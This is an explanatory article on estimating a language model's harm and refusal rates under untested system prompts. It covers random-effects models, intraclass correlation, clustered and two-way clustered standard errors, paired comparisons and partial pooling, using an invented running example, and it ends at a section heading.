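# Estimating a language model's safety under untested system prompts with random-effects models

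## What does a safety score from a sample of system prompts estimate?

Random-effects models treat the units in a study, such as patients, schools or words, as draws from a larger population. Evaluators of language models can use them to estimate a model's safety under untested system prompts from its results under tested ones. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a model receives before any user writes to it. It might limit the model to questions about tax returns, have it talk like a pirate, or ask it to write violent fiction for adults. The operator is the company or person who writes these instructions and deploys the model in a product. A model's refusals and harmful answers change with the system prompt, and a widely used model runs under far more system prompts than any evaluator can test.

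In a typical test, the evaluator sets one system prompt and sends the model a request, which is a user message used as a test question. A judge, either a person or a second model, labels the response as harmful, safe or a refusal. The harm rate is the share of responses labelled harmful, and the refusal rate is the share labelled refusals. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request under the same system prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that when evaluators collect only one response per prompt, chance variation between responses is mistaken for a difference between prompts, which can make the wording of a prompt look more influential than it is.

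The results form a table with a row for each system prompt and a column for each request. A filled cell holds the judge's label, 1 for harmful and 0 for anything else, or several labels if the evaluator repeated that request. In a crossed design, the evaluator sends every request under every system prompt, so every cell is filled. An evaluator can instead send a different batch of requests under each system prompt, which leaves most cells empty.

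The invented example used throughout has the second layout. An evaluator tests each of 20 system prompts with 50 harmful requests, never reusing a request, and collects one response to each. The judge labels 40 of the 1,000 responses harmful.

| | Requests 1–50 | Requests 51–100 | … | Requests 951–1,000 | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt 1 | 1 harmful | – | … | – | 2% |
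| System prompt 2 | – | 4 harmful | … | – | 8% |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| System prompt 20 | – | – | … | 2 harmful | 4% |
| All 20 | | | | | 4% |

The last column gives a rough estimate, based on 50 responses, of each system prompt's true harm rate, which is the share of responses that would be labeled harmful over an endless supply of similar requests. If the true rate is exactly 4%, a batch of 50 will contain no harmful responses about 13% of the time and four or more about 14% of the time. So system prompts 1 and 2 might well have the same true rate. The spread of the true rates can't be read directly off the table, so the example also assumes that they have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across system prompts.

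### Four quantities behind one percentage

The evaluator's reported figure of 4% could estimate several different quantities. The true harm rates of the tested system prompts are denoted p₁ to p₂₀. The prompt population is the set of all system prompts that someone wants to draw a conclusion about, together with the weight each one carries.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
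| Mean over the tested system prompts | (p₁ + … + p₂₀) / 20 | Estimate: 4% |
| Mean over the prompt population | μ, the average of p over every system prompt in the population | Estimate: also 4%, but less certain |
| Spread or quantile of the population | τ, the standard deviation of p, or the rate that only one system prompt in ten exceeds | τ = 3 points |
| Rate of one particular new system prompt | p for that system prompt | Best guess: 4%, typically wrong by about 3 points |

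The mean score over the tested system prompts is enough when the conclusion concerns only those prompts. For example, a developer may rerun the same 20 prompts on every new version of its model to check whether an update has made it less safe on them. An operator that has exactly 20 products and has tested them all also needs only the mean.

The population mean matters to a developer that is about to open a model to operators in general and wants to know how much harm to expect overall. The evaluator then uses the 20 system prompts only to estimate that mean. A different 20 would have given a somewhat different average, and the margin of error has to account for that variation.

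Neither mean shows how the harm is distributed. Suppose nine system prompts in ten have a true harm rate of 3% and the tenth has 13%. The mean is 4% and the standard deviation is 3 points, as in the example. If instead half of all system prompts had a rate of 1% and the other half 7%, the mean and standard deviation would be the same. A developer that reviews every deployment with a harm rate above 10% would have to review a tenth of its operators in the first population and none in the second. Decisions about whom to review, what to forbid in a system prompt, or what maximum harm rate to promise depend on a quantile or on the share of system prompts above a limit, and the standard deviation gives only partial information about either. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) focuses on estimating the spread itself. Its method treats configurations of a system, such as prompt templates, as the units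 of evaluation, and estimates from a small number of trials how much performance varies across them.

An operator about to launch a product cares only about the rate for its own system prompt. Without other information, the mean of 4% is a sensible guess, but the rates for individual system prompts typically differ from the mean by about 3 percentage points. Testing 200 or 2,000 other system prompts would give a more precise estimate of the mean but would not reduce that variation. The operator would learn more by testing its own system prompt.

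### Fixed and random effects

Statisticians call the effect of a tested unit fixed if the researcher studies that unit for its own sake, and random if the researcher treats it as one draw from a population. The same 20 system prompts can be treated either way, and the data can't determine which is right. A developer rerunning its standard suite may treat their effects as fixed, but a developer planning a release has to treat them as random.

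In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this problem the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" and illustrated it with a thought experiment taken from Edmund Coleman. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies Clark's argument to claims about what GPT-4 can do and retells the thought experiment. One experimenter believes that some measurement is higher for nouns than for verbs. He tests participants on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds a statistically significant difference in the direction he expected. A second experimenter believes the opposite, uses different nouns and verbs, and finds a significant difference the other way. Both results may be correct for the words tested, but both experimenters are wrong to generalize to all nouns and verbs, because their statistics account for the random choice of participants but not the random choice of words. Recruiting more participants would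 make each experimenter more confident without correcting this error.

The same thing can happen with system prompts. Suppose two evaluators each draw 20 system prompts from the population in the running example and collect so many responses that they know each prompt's true rate exactly. Their averages will still typically differ by about one percentage point (the standard deviation of the difference is 3 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.95). If each evaluator computes a margin of error from the responses alone, it will be close to zero, and the two reports will contradict each other.

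Researchers could avoid the fallacy by limiting their claims to the materials they tested. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* compares two possible titles for the same brain-imaging paper, one listing the three nouns and three verbs that participants saw and the other referring to nouns and verbs in general. Almost any researcher would choose the second, since the word "chair" is of little interest except as an example of a noun. Coleman had already remarked that many studies of language lose their scientific purpose if their conclusions apply only to the materials used. Much the same is true of a safety score. "4% under these 20 system prompts" is a defensible claim, but a reader deciding whether to release a model will take it to be about deployment.

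How much the fallacy distorts results depends on how much the items vary. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which no real effect existed and counted how often the usual tests found one anyway. F1 accounts only for the random choice of participants, and F2 only for the random choice of words. In extreme cases, their false-positive rates were at least ten times the intended rate. F′ and its approximation min F′, which account for both, became very conservative when the items differed little. The fallacy therefore matters little when an evaluator's system prompts all produce nearly the same harm rate, but the evaluator first has to establish that they do.

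Tal Yarkoni extended this criticism beyond words. In *The generalizability crisis* (2020; in print 2022), he observed that psychologists routinely model participants as random but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they mean to generalize over those too. He argued that a verbal claim and its statistical model must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. If the statistical model omits a source of variation that the claim covers, false positives can increase and the broad conclusion may have little to do with the estimate. A claim about a language model's safety in deployment generalizes over system prompts and requests, and usually over judges too, since few people mean "harmful according to this particular judge". Treating only system prompts as random still leaves out the variation among requests and judges.

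Yarkoni's diagnosis drew objections. *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), a published commentary, holds that psychology already has two established ways of judging how far a finding generalizes, one falsificationist and one confirmationist, and that Yarkoni rejects both in favour of a third, which it calls "neo-operationalism". The commentary argues that his approach cannot work because nobody can define the universe of all possible ways to operationalize a concept (turn it into something measurable), and because a hypothetical concept does not reduce to its measurements.

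This objection has less force against a harm rate than against a psychological theory. The system prompts that ran on a developer's service last month form a definite list, even if outsiders cannot see it, and a harm rate over that list is a frequency that doesn't depend on a hypothetical concept. The objection has more force against broader claims. Nobody can list all the system prompts that operators might write next year, and no collection of measured rates captures everything that "this model is safe" means. Random-effects methods suit narrower claims about a population that somebody has described.

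### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the same distinction in official guidance on AI testing in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026; NIST AI 800-3) separates two meanings of a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on exactly those questions, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

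The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy tend to be nearly the same number, but they have different confidence intervals, the ranges that express statistical uncertainty around an estimate. NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the publication, compares 95% intervals for a selection of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the selection of the questions from a larger population. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who mistakes a difference in benchmark accuracy for one in generalized accuracy would be choosing a model based on its performance on those particular questions.

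Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had earlier set out arithmetic that makes the gap easy to see. He treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population" and splits the variance of an average score over n questions, with K answers to each, into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between questions + variance within a question / K) / n

The first part comes from which questions happened to be drawn, and the second from which answers the model happened to give. Benchmark accuracy involves only the second part, because the benchmark's questions are fixed. In one of Miller's illustrations, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. For a test of 100 such questions, the standard errors (the typical size of the error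 in the average) are as follows:

| Answers per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 6 | 1.7 points | 3.3 points |
| No limit | 0 | 2.9 points |

More answers per question can eliminate the uncertainty about accuracy on the benchmark, but only part of the uncertainty about accuracy across the population. The first row also explains a pattern in the intervals that NIST computed from real models. The textbook formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, gives 5.0 points here, which is right for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. NIST also demonstrates a regression model that narrows the intervals for generalized accuracy but requires additional assumptions.

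Both NIST's population and Miller's consist of questions. Applying the distinction to system prompts extends their work, but the arithmetic stays the same, with a system prompt in place of a question and the responses under it in place of repeated answers. Miller's examples include a mathematics test of 5,000 questions and a programming test of 164, but a safety evaluator may have only 20 system prompts, so the score depends much more on which ones are sampled. The questions in a benchmark also usually share a format and a purpose, while system prompts come from operators who want quite different things. Finally, deployed system prompts are a real, finite population, unlike Miller's hypothetical and infinite population of questions, and some are used far more than others.

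### Equal weight or weight by traffic

Because of that last difference, the population mean can be defined in two ways. An equally weighted mean counts every system prompt once, while a traffic-weighted mean weights each one by the number of conversations that use it. Under traffic weighting, a system prompt used in a million conversations counts a million times as much as one used in a single conversation.

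In the earlier example, nine system prompts in ten have a harm rate of 3% and the tenth has 13%, so the equally weighted mean is 4%. If the riskier tenth handles half of all traffic, the traffic-weighted mean is 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 3 = 8%. If it handles only 1% of traffic, the weighted mean is 3.1%. In general, the traffic-weighted mean exceeds the equally weighted mean by the covariance between traffic and harm rate, divided by the average traffic per system prompt. The two means are equal when traffic and harm rate are uncorrelated, which an evaluator has no reason to assume in advance. Weighting by traffic also changes the quantiles. When the riskier tenth handles half of all traffic, half of all conversations take place under a system prompt with a 13% harm rate, although only one system prompt in ten has that rate.

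Weighting system prompts equally suits claims about operators, such as what a typical new customer should expect, while weighting them by traffic suits claims about users. Both calculations assume that the tested prompts resemble a random sample from the population. If the sample is skewed, weighting corrects only part of the resulting bias.

A forecast of the total number of harmful responses should weight each system prompt by the number of harmful requests it receives, because the 4% in the running example is a rate per harmful request. Traffic only approximates this weight. A homework helper with ten million conversations, of which one in 100,000 contains a harmful request, receives 100 such requests. A small fiction site with 50,000 conversations, of which one in 50 contains a harmful request, receives 1,000. The fiction site's system prompt should therefore count ten times as much as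 the homework helper's, although it has one two-hundredth of the traffic.

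## How uncertain is an average when many responses share a system prompt?

In the running example, a response chosen at random has a 4% chance of being harmful. If one response under a system prompt is harmful, that system prompt is probably more permissive than average, and the chance that another response under it is harmful rises to about 6%. Responses under the same system prompt are therefore partly redundant, so a thousand responses under 20 system prompts provide less information about the population mean than one response under each of a thousand system prompts.

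The textbook standard error of a percentage does not account for this redundancy. For 1,000 independent responses and a mean of 4%, it is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or 0.62 percentage points. An evaluator who uses that figure for a claim about untested system prompts overstates the claim's precision.

### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

A harmful response scores 1 and any other response scores 0. If the evaluator picks a system prompt at random and then samples one response under it, the score has variance σ² = μ(1 − μ) = 0.0384, where μ is the population mean of 0.04.

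Now take two responses, to different requests, under the same system prompt. If its true harm rate is p, both responses are harmful with probability p². The average of p² over the population is μ² + τ², where τ is the standard deviation of the true rates. In the example this comes to 0.0016 + 0.0009 = 0.0025. (Dividing 0.0025 by 0.04 gives the 6% above.) Two independent responses would both be harmful with probability μ² only. The excess, τ², is the covariance of the two scores, and dividing it by the variance gives the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

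ICC = τ² / (μ(1 − μ)) = 0.0009 / 0.0384 ≈ 0.023

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the correlation between two responses under the same system prompt. It is also the share of the total variance that lies between system prompts. With an ICC of 0.02, the other 98% of the variance comes from differences among requests and from randomness in how the model generates text.

The variance of an average follows by counting pairs. The sum of n scores under one system prompt has a variance made up of n terms equal to σ² and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ICC × σ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of that system prompt's measured rate. If the evaluator drew J system prompts independently, dividing again by J gives the variance of the overall average:

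variance of the average = σ² / (Jn) × [1 + (n − 1) × ICC]

The part before the brackets is the variance that Jn independent responses would have. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. In the example, it equals 1 + 49 × 0.0234, or 2.15. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of that, rising from 0.62 to 0.91 points, so the 1,000 responses estimate the average about as precisely as 466 independent ones would.

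Even an ICC as small as 0.023 can matter when n is large, because the formula multiplies it by n − 1. In the next table, the number of system prompts stays at 20 while the number of responses under each increases.

| Responses per system prompt | Naive standard error | Design effect | Correct standard error | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.62 points | 2.15 | 0.91 points | 466 |
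| 500 | 0.20 points | 12.7 | 0.70 points | 788 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 points | 118 | 0.67 points | 846 |

With 5,000 responses per system prompt, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of almost 11. Collecting more responses under these 20 system prompts can never make the average more precise than 853 independent responses would (20 divided by the ICC).

Real refusal data can show inflation of this size. *RAW* (2026) analyses logged conversations between users and deployed models, where many observations can come from the same user. One of its estimates, for GPT-3.5-turbo, was statistically significant when the analysis treated observations as independent. Clustering by user multiplied the standard error by 6.55, a design effect of about 43, and the estimate was no longer significant.

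### Miller's clustered standard error

The design-effect formula requires a value for the ICC and assumes the same number of responses under every system prompt. A clustered standard error needs neither, because the evaluator computes it directly from the scores. Social scientists developed the technique, and Miller's 2024 paper brought it into language-model evaluation. His clusters are groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. With system prompts as the clusters, his formula is:

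SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/N²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| SE² | Square of the naive standard error | 0.0000384 |
| N | Total number of responses | 1,000 |
| s_ic − s̄ | Score of response i under system prompt c, minus the overall mean | 0.96 if harmful, −0.04 if not |
| (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) | Product for two different responses under the same system prompt | 0.0009 on average |
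| Triple sum | Total of these products over all such pairs under all system prompts | 49,000 ordered pairs, total about 44 |

Dividing 44 by N² and adding SE² gives 0.0000825, whose square root is again 0.91 points. The sum leaves out pairs of responses from different system prompts because the formula assumes that the evaluator drew the system prompts independently. If responses under the same system prompt are uncorrelated, the products average out to about zero, leaving the naive error. If those responses always agree, each system prompt counts as a single observation.

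To compute the clustered standard error, the evaluator counts the harmful responses under each system prompt, subtracts the number expected at the overall mean (2 in 50), and squares the difference. The evaluator then adds up the 20 squares, takes the square root of the total, and divides by N. System prompt 1, with one harmful response, adds 1 to the total, and system prompt 2, with four, adds 4. If every system prompt had the same true harm rate, the squares would average about 1.9. With the assumed spread of 3 percentage points, they average about 4.1. When every system prompt has the same number of responses, this method is equivalent to treating the 20 measured harm rates as 20 data points.

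The standard error is larger when the number of requests varies between system prompts. Suppose the evaluator sent 525 of the 1,000 requests under one system prompt and 25 under each of the other 19. That one system prompt would then have more than half the weight in the average, and the standard error would be 1.72 points. Averaging the 20 measured rates with equal weight would reduce it to 1.08 points.

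*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how Miller's formula relates to a random-effects model. If each cluster shifts its scores by a random amount with variance τ², then every pair of scores within a cluster has covariance τ², and the triple sum in Miller's formula has the value that the model implies. The two can disagree when responses are more strongly correlated in some clusters than in others, because the model uses one pooled value of τ² while Miller's formula estimates the variance of the mean from the observed pairs.

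Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain groups of questions about a shared passage, and MGSM contains the same mathematics questions in several languages.

| Benchmark | Average questions per cluster | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16.4 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
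| MGSM | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

A ratio of 3.05 means a design effect of about 9, so the naive analysis of DROP treated the data as if they contained about nine times as much information as they did. DROP's clusters are smaller than the 50-response clusters in the running example, but questions about one passage are evidently much more alike than responses under one system prompt in that example.

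Software has since made the method easy to use. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, lets evaluators name a cluster variable when computing a standard error (UK AISI, *Scoring Metrics*). For scores of 0 or 1, its documentation recommends a Wilson interval, which cannot extend below zero and which Inspect bases on an effective sample size when responses are clustered. In the running example, the effective sample size is 466 and the 95% interval is 2.6% to 6.2%, compared with 3.0% to 5.4% for 1,000 independent responses. *evalci* (2026), a Python library built on Miller's methods, notes that researchers still mostly report scores without error bars and argues that what they lacked was a standard implementation.

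*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) criticizes the use of confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem, including Miller's clustered intervals, for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used the design effect to make predictions in advance and tested them on real benchmark results, which Miller had not done. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. The commonly used thresholds, from *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) and *GYROval*, are roughly 20 and 50 clusters.

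Another problem arises when harmful responses are very rare. If the judge labels none of the 1,000 responses harmful, every deviation from the mean is zero, and so are both standard errors. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared refusals of the same 100 requests in English and Somali, and it had the same problem when a model refused every request. Resampling the data always gave a refusal rate of 100%, so the study reported a Wilson interval of 96% to 100% instead.

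### Choosing the unit to cluster on

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) treat whether to cluster as a question of study design. The answer depends on how researchers sampled the units and assigned treatments to them, and correlation within groups doesn't settle it alone. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) similarly advises evaluators to cluster on the unit of randomization, which is the system prompt when the claim is about a population of system prompts. If the claim is about only the 20 tested system prompts, the right standard error is 0.61 points, almost the same as the naive one.

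Clustering by model instead of by request can widen an interval considerably. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 141 biology requests to 19 models, five times each, under a single system prompt. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's interface as through the others. The 95% interval for that ratio ran from 14.6 to 30.3 when clustered by request and from 5.7 to 77.6 when clustered by model. The wider interval is more relevant because the claim is about providers, and only four of the 19 models were Anthropic's. Adding requests would do little to narrow it.

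Clustering by system prompt already allows for the similarity between repeated runs that are nested within a system prompt. If an evaluator sends each request five times under a system prompt, all five responses belong to that system prompt's cluster and need no extra adjustment.

### When the same requests recur under every system prompt

The running example never reuses a request. The evaluator might instead use a crossed design, sending the same 50 requests under all 20 system prompts. The table would still contain 1,000 responses, but responses to the same request would be correlated even when their system prompts differ, because some requests are more likely than others to draw a harmful answer whatever the system prompt. If the 50 requests happen to be unusually provocative, all 20 measured rates will be too high, and the evaluator cannot detect this from the spread among those rates.

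Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, developed a correction for tables of this kind (this Miller is the economist Douglas Miller). It allows a correlation between any two observations that share a row or a column, and combines three ordinary clustered variances:

V(two-way) = V(by system prompt) + V(by request) − V(by cell)

A cell is one request under one system prompt. We subtract the last term because the other two terms each include the pairs of responses that share both a system prompt and a request. With one response in each cell, the last term is the naive variance.

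Suppose the requests' harm rates, averaged over system prompts, have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The three variances are then about 0.825, 0.859 and 0.384 squared percentage points, which gives a two-way variance of 1.300 and a standard error of 1.14 points. Clustering by system prompt alone would give a standard error of about 0.91 points, missing most of the uncertainty that comes from having only 50 different requests.

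The theory behind two-way clustering requires many clusters in both dimensions, so 10,000 requests cannot make up for having too few system prompts. The subtraction can also produce a negative variance. Cameron and colleagues found that this happens infrequently and suggested using the larger of the two one-way standard errors when it does. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch, 2018) gives a variance estimator that is always positive, and simulations in the paper suggest that it may be accurate even with very few clusters.

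They also justified the pigeonhole bootstrap as an alternative. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data. Resampling individual responses is a mistake in a crossed table. By the formula in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), it would capture only about a fiftieth of the variance that the system prompts contribute here. The pigeonhole version resamples whole rows and columns and keeps the cells where they meet.

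*Framing the Narrative* (2026) illustrates the effect of this correction. The study tests whether language models mimic the user's ideology, and its data cross 116 survey questions with up to 2,700 user biographies, which vary the context much as system prompts do. After two-way clustering, the large effect of a user's ideology remained, but several small effects of race and age were no longer significant.

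### Comparing two models

A developer often wants to know whether a new model is safer than the old one. Suppose the old model has a measured harm rate of 4% and the new one 2%, each with a standard error of 0.91 percentage points. If the developer tested them on separate samples of system prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(0.91² + 0.91²), or about 1.3 points, so a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

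If both models faced the same system prompts and requests, this calculation is too pessimistic. A permissive system prompt tends to raise both models' harm rates, and a provocative request may do the same. The developer should therefore subtract one model's score from the other's in every cell and analyse the differences, in which these shared influences cancel. In terms of the two standard errors and the correlation r between the models' scores:

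SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' measured harm rates across the 20 system prompts. If r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.28 to 0.91 points, and the 2-point improvement becomes statistically significant. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on individual questions in popular benchmarks. Harm rates across system prompts may be more or less correlated than that, but a developer can check this in its own data.

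Paired differences still need to be clustered by system prompt. A role-play instruction may make the old model more permissive without affecting the new one, and the differences under that system prompt will then be similar. Miller's formula for paired, clustered data is the earlier clustered formula with each score replaced by a difference. If the same requests recur across system prompts, the two-way correction also applies to the differences.

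*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how much clustering remains after pairing. It compared models of neighbouring rank on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 14 subject categories of about 859 questions each. The median ICC of the differences was 0.001, but because the clusters were so large, the median design effect was 1.88. For one pair of models it was 31.5, because the gap between them was concentrated in particular subjects.

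Developers comparing several candidate models also face the problem of multiple comparisons. Four models make six pairs. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected tests produced at least one false difference 19% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each test, lowered the rate to about 4%.

### What a clustered standard error leaves out

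Clustered standard errors correct the margin of error around a mean without changing the mean. *A validity-guided workflow* recommends using them as the simpler option when the grouping is not itself of interest, and reporting the number of clusters and the ICC with the result. In the running example, researchers would report a harm rate of 4% with a standard error of 0.91 percentage points, from 1,000 responses under 20 system prompts with an ICC of 0.023.

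An operator cannot learn much about its own product from that report. System prompt 2 had a measured harm rate of 8%, and the clustered standard error doesn't show how much of the excess over 4% was luck. It doesn't describe the distribution of harm rates either. Two populations with the same mean and standard deviation, such as the pair compared earlier, would both have a standard error of 0.91 points in this design, even if only one of them had system prompts with harm rates above 10%. To estimate individual rates or their distribution, the evaluator has to model the differences between system prompts explicitly. Keller and colleagues do this for benchmark questions, using a regression model that breaks down the variance and estimates each question's difficulty.

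## How does a mixed-effects model describe differences between system prompts?

An evaluator can estimate how much of system prompt 2's excess over the 4% average is luck by fitting a mixed-effects model, a regression with both fixed and random effects (also called a hierarchical or multilevel model). The evaluator assumes that the system prompts' true harm rates follow some distribution, and uses all 1,000 responses to estimate both that distribution and each prompt's rate.

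### Building the model

A regression that added effects directly to harm rates could predict a negative rate, for example by subtracting 5 percentage points from 4%. Effects are therefore usually added to the logit of the harm rate p. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and it can take any value. A rate of 4% has odds of 1 to 24 and a logit of about −3.2. Adding 0.8 to the logit multiplies the odds by about 2.2.

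In the simplest version, every response has the same logit, β₀. The next version lets system prompts differ:

logit(p_s) = β₀ + u_s, where u_s ~ Normal(0, σ_u²)

Here β₀ is a fixed effect and u_s is the random effect of system prompt s. With β₀ = −3.5 and σ_u = 0.8, the model gives a mean rate of 3.9% and a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, close to the running example. A system prompt with u_s = 0.8, one standard deviation above the centre, has a rate of 6.3%, and one with u_s = −0.8 has a rate of 1.3%.

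Requests differ too, so a crossed design calls for a second random effect, v_r, for request r. A third one, w_sr, covers the interaction, because a system prompt can affect some requests more than others. An instruction to write violent fiction may make the model describe a stabbing without making it any more willing to write malware. The full model also includes a fixed effect for the type of system prompt, such as persona, customer service or coding:

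y_srk ~ Bernoulli(p_sr)

logit(p_sr) = β₀ + β_type(s) + u_s + v_r + w_sr

Here y_srk is the score of the k-th response to request r under system prompt s. The Bernoulli distribution works like a weighted coin flip and accounts for chance variation between repeated responses.

| Term | What it describes | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | The centre of the distribution, for a reference type of system prompt | Any |
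| β_type | Average difference between types | Several system prompts of each type |
| u_s | How permissive one system prompt is | Several responses under each system prompt |
| v_r | How provocative one request is | The same request under several system prompts |
| w_sr | A particular system prompt's effect on a particular request | Repeated responses to the same request under the same system prompt |

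The running example uses each request only once, so the evaluator cannot separate v_r and w_sr from chance. They would leave both terms out and estimate only u_s, the differences between system prompts.

In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the full model is:

```
glmer(harmful ~ type + (1 | system_prompt) + (1 | request) +
        (1 | system_prompt:request),
      family = binomial, data = responses)
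```

The software adds the intercept β₀ automatically, and each term of the form `(1 | x)` creates one random effect for every level of x. The running example needs only `harmful ~ 1 + (1 | system_prompt)`.

Researchers already use mixed-effects models for refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) models the probability of a refusal with fixed effects for race, topic and whether the user's identity is implicit, and a random intercept for each text prompt. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) looks for the prompts that produce the best recommendations, so it makes each prompt a fixed effect and treats users, language models and metrics as random effects. That model can rank the tested prompts, but it doesn't estimate how much an untested prompt would differ from them.

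Adding prompt types to the model changes the meaning of its other terms. Suppose customer-service prompts have an intercept of −4 and persona prompts have a coefficient of 1.2. The typical customer-service prompt has a harm rate of 1.8%, and the typical persona prompt has a rate of 5.7%. σ_u now describes only the variation among system prompts of the same type. If seven of the 20 system prompts are personas, the estimate for personas depends only on those seven. To get a mean for the whole prompt population, the evaluator has to weight each type by its share of that population.

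### Partial pooling

Consider a system prompt with 5 harmful responses in 50. Its own data suggest a harm rate of 10%, but the other system prompts suggest that rates near 4% are more common. Partial pooling estimates its rate as a compromise between the two:

estimate = μ + B × (measured rate − μ)

B = τ² / (τ² + v/n)

As before, μ is the population mean and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates. n is the number of responses, and v is the average variance of a single score under a given system prompt, which is μ(1 − μ) − τ², or 0.0375. With 50 responses, B = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00075), or about 0.55, and the estimate is 4 + 0.55 × 6 = 7.3%. The logistic model with β₀ = −3.5 and σ_u = 0.8 gives the same figure when its estimate is averaged over the plausible rates. Adding about 42 imaginary responses with a harm rate of 4% to the 50 real ones would also give this result.

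By the same formula, the estimate for system prompt 2 is 6.2%, which amounts to treating a little under half of its excess over the mean as luck. The estimate for system prompt 1 rises from 2% to 2.9%. Statisticians call this movement towards the mean shrinkage. It weakens with more data: a measured rate of 10% becomes 5.2% with 10 responses and 9.5% with 500. It also weakens when system prompts vary more. With 50 responses, a measured rate of 10% would become 4.7% if τ were 1 percentage point and 9.0% if τ were 6 points.

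Shrinkage corrects for the bias that arises when an evaluator picks out the system prompts with the highest measured rates. These prompts tend to be permissive and to have been measured too high by chance, so their measured rates usually fall on a retest. But shrinkage makes the estimates for true outliers worse. A system prompt with a true rate of 13% would be estimated at 8.9% on average, and such prompts are the ones a safety reviewer most wants to find.

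A reviewer should therefore look at the whole range of plausible rates. For the system prompt with 5 harmful responses in 50, the logistic model gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 14%, which includes the population mean. The probability that this prompt's true rate exceeds 10% is about 17%, compared with 5% for a randomly chosen system prompt. Even though the prompt's estimated rate is below 10%, a developer that wants to catch most of the worst deployments might reasonably test it further.

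### The typical rate and the mean rate

A system prompt with u_s = 0 has the median harm rate, which is 2.9% when β₀ = −3.5. The mean over all system prompts is higher, at 3.9%, because equal steps on the logit scale change the harm rate by unequal amounts. Raising u_s from 0 by one standard deviation adds 3.4 percentage points, while lowering it by the same amount subtracts only 1.6.

Converting a fitted intercept directly into a percentage gives the median harm rate. Half of all system prompts have a lower rate, so the median suits a statement about a typical operator. Expected harm across the population depends on the mean, and a developer that used the median to forecast it would underestimate it by about a quarter. To get the mean, the evaluator can simulate many values of u_s, convert each one to a harm rate, and average the results. Evaluators should state which figure they report.

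The gap between the typical and mean harm rates becomes much wider when the model includes request effects. Suppose β₀ is −5, the standard deviation is 0.8 between system prompts and 2 between requests, and there is no interaction. The typical request under the typical system prompt then has a harm rate of 0.7%, but the mean across all system prompts and requests is 3.8%, because a minority of provocative requests produces most of the harm.

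The intraclass correlation (ICC) also depends on the choice of scale. Some software reports it on the logit scale, as σ_u² / (σ_u² + π²/3), which is 0.16 when σ_u is 0.8. On the scale of the 0 and 1 scores, the same model has an ICC of 0.03, which is the value to use in the design-effect formula. Weidener and colleagues reported a variance between requests of 0.405 on the log-odds scale and an ICC of about 0.022. The logit-scale formula would give 0.11 for the same variance.

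They took the low ICC to confirm that clustered standard errors were appropriate and a full mixed model was unnecessary. Clustered errors suit their comparison between providers, but with 95 responses to each request, even an ICC of 0.022 would triple the variance of a simple average compared with independent responses.

### Willingness to refuse and ability to discriminate

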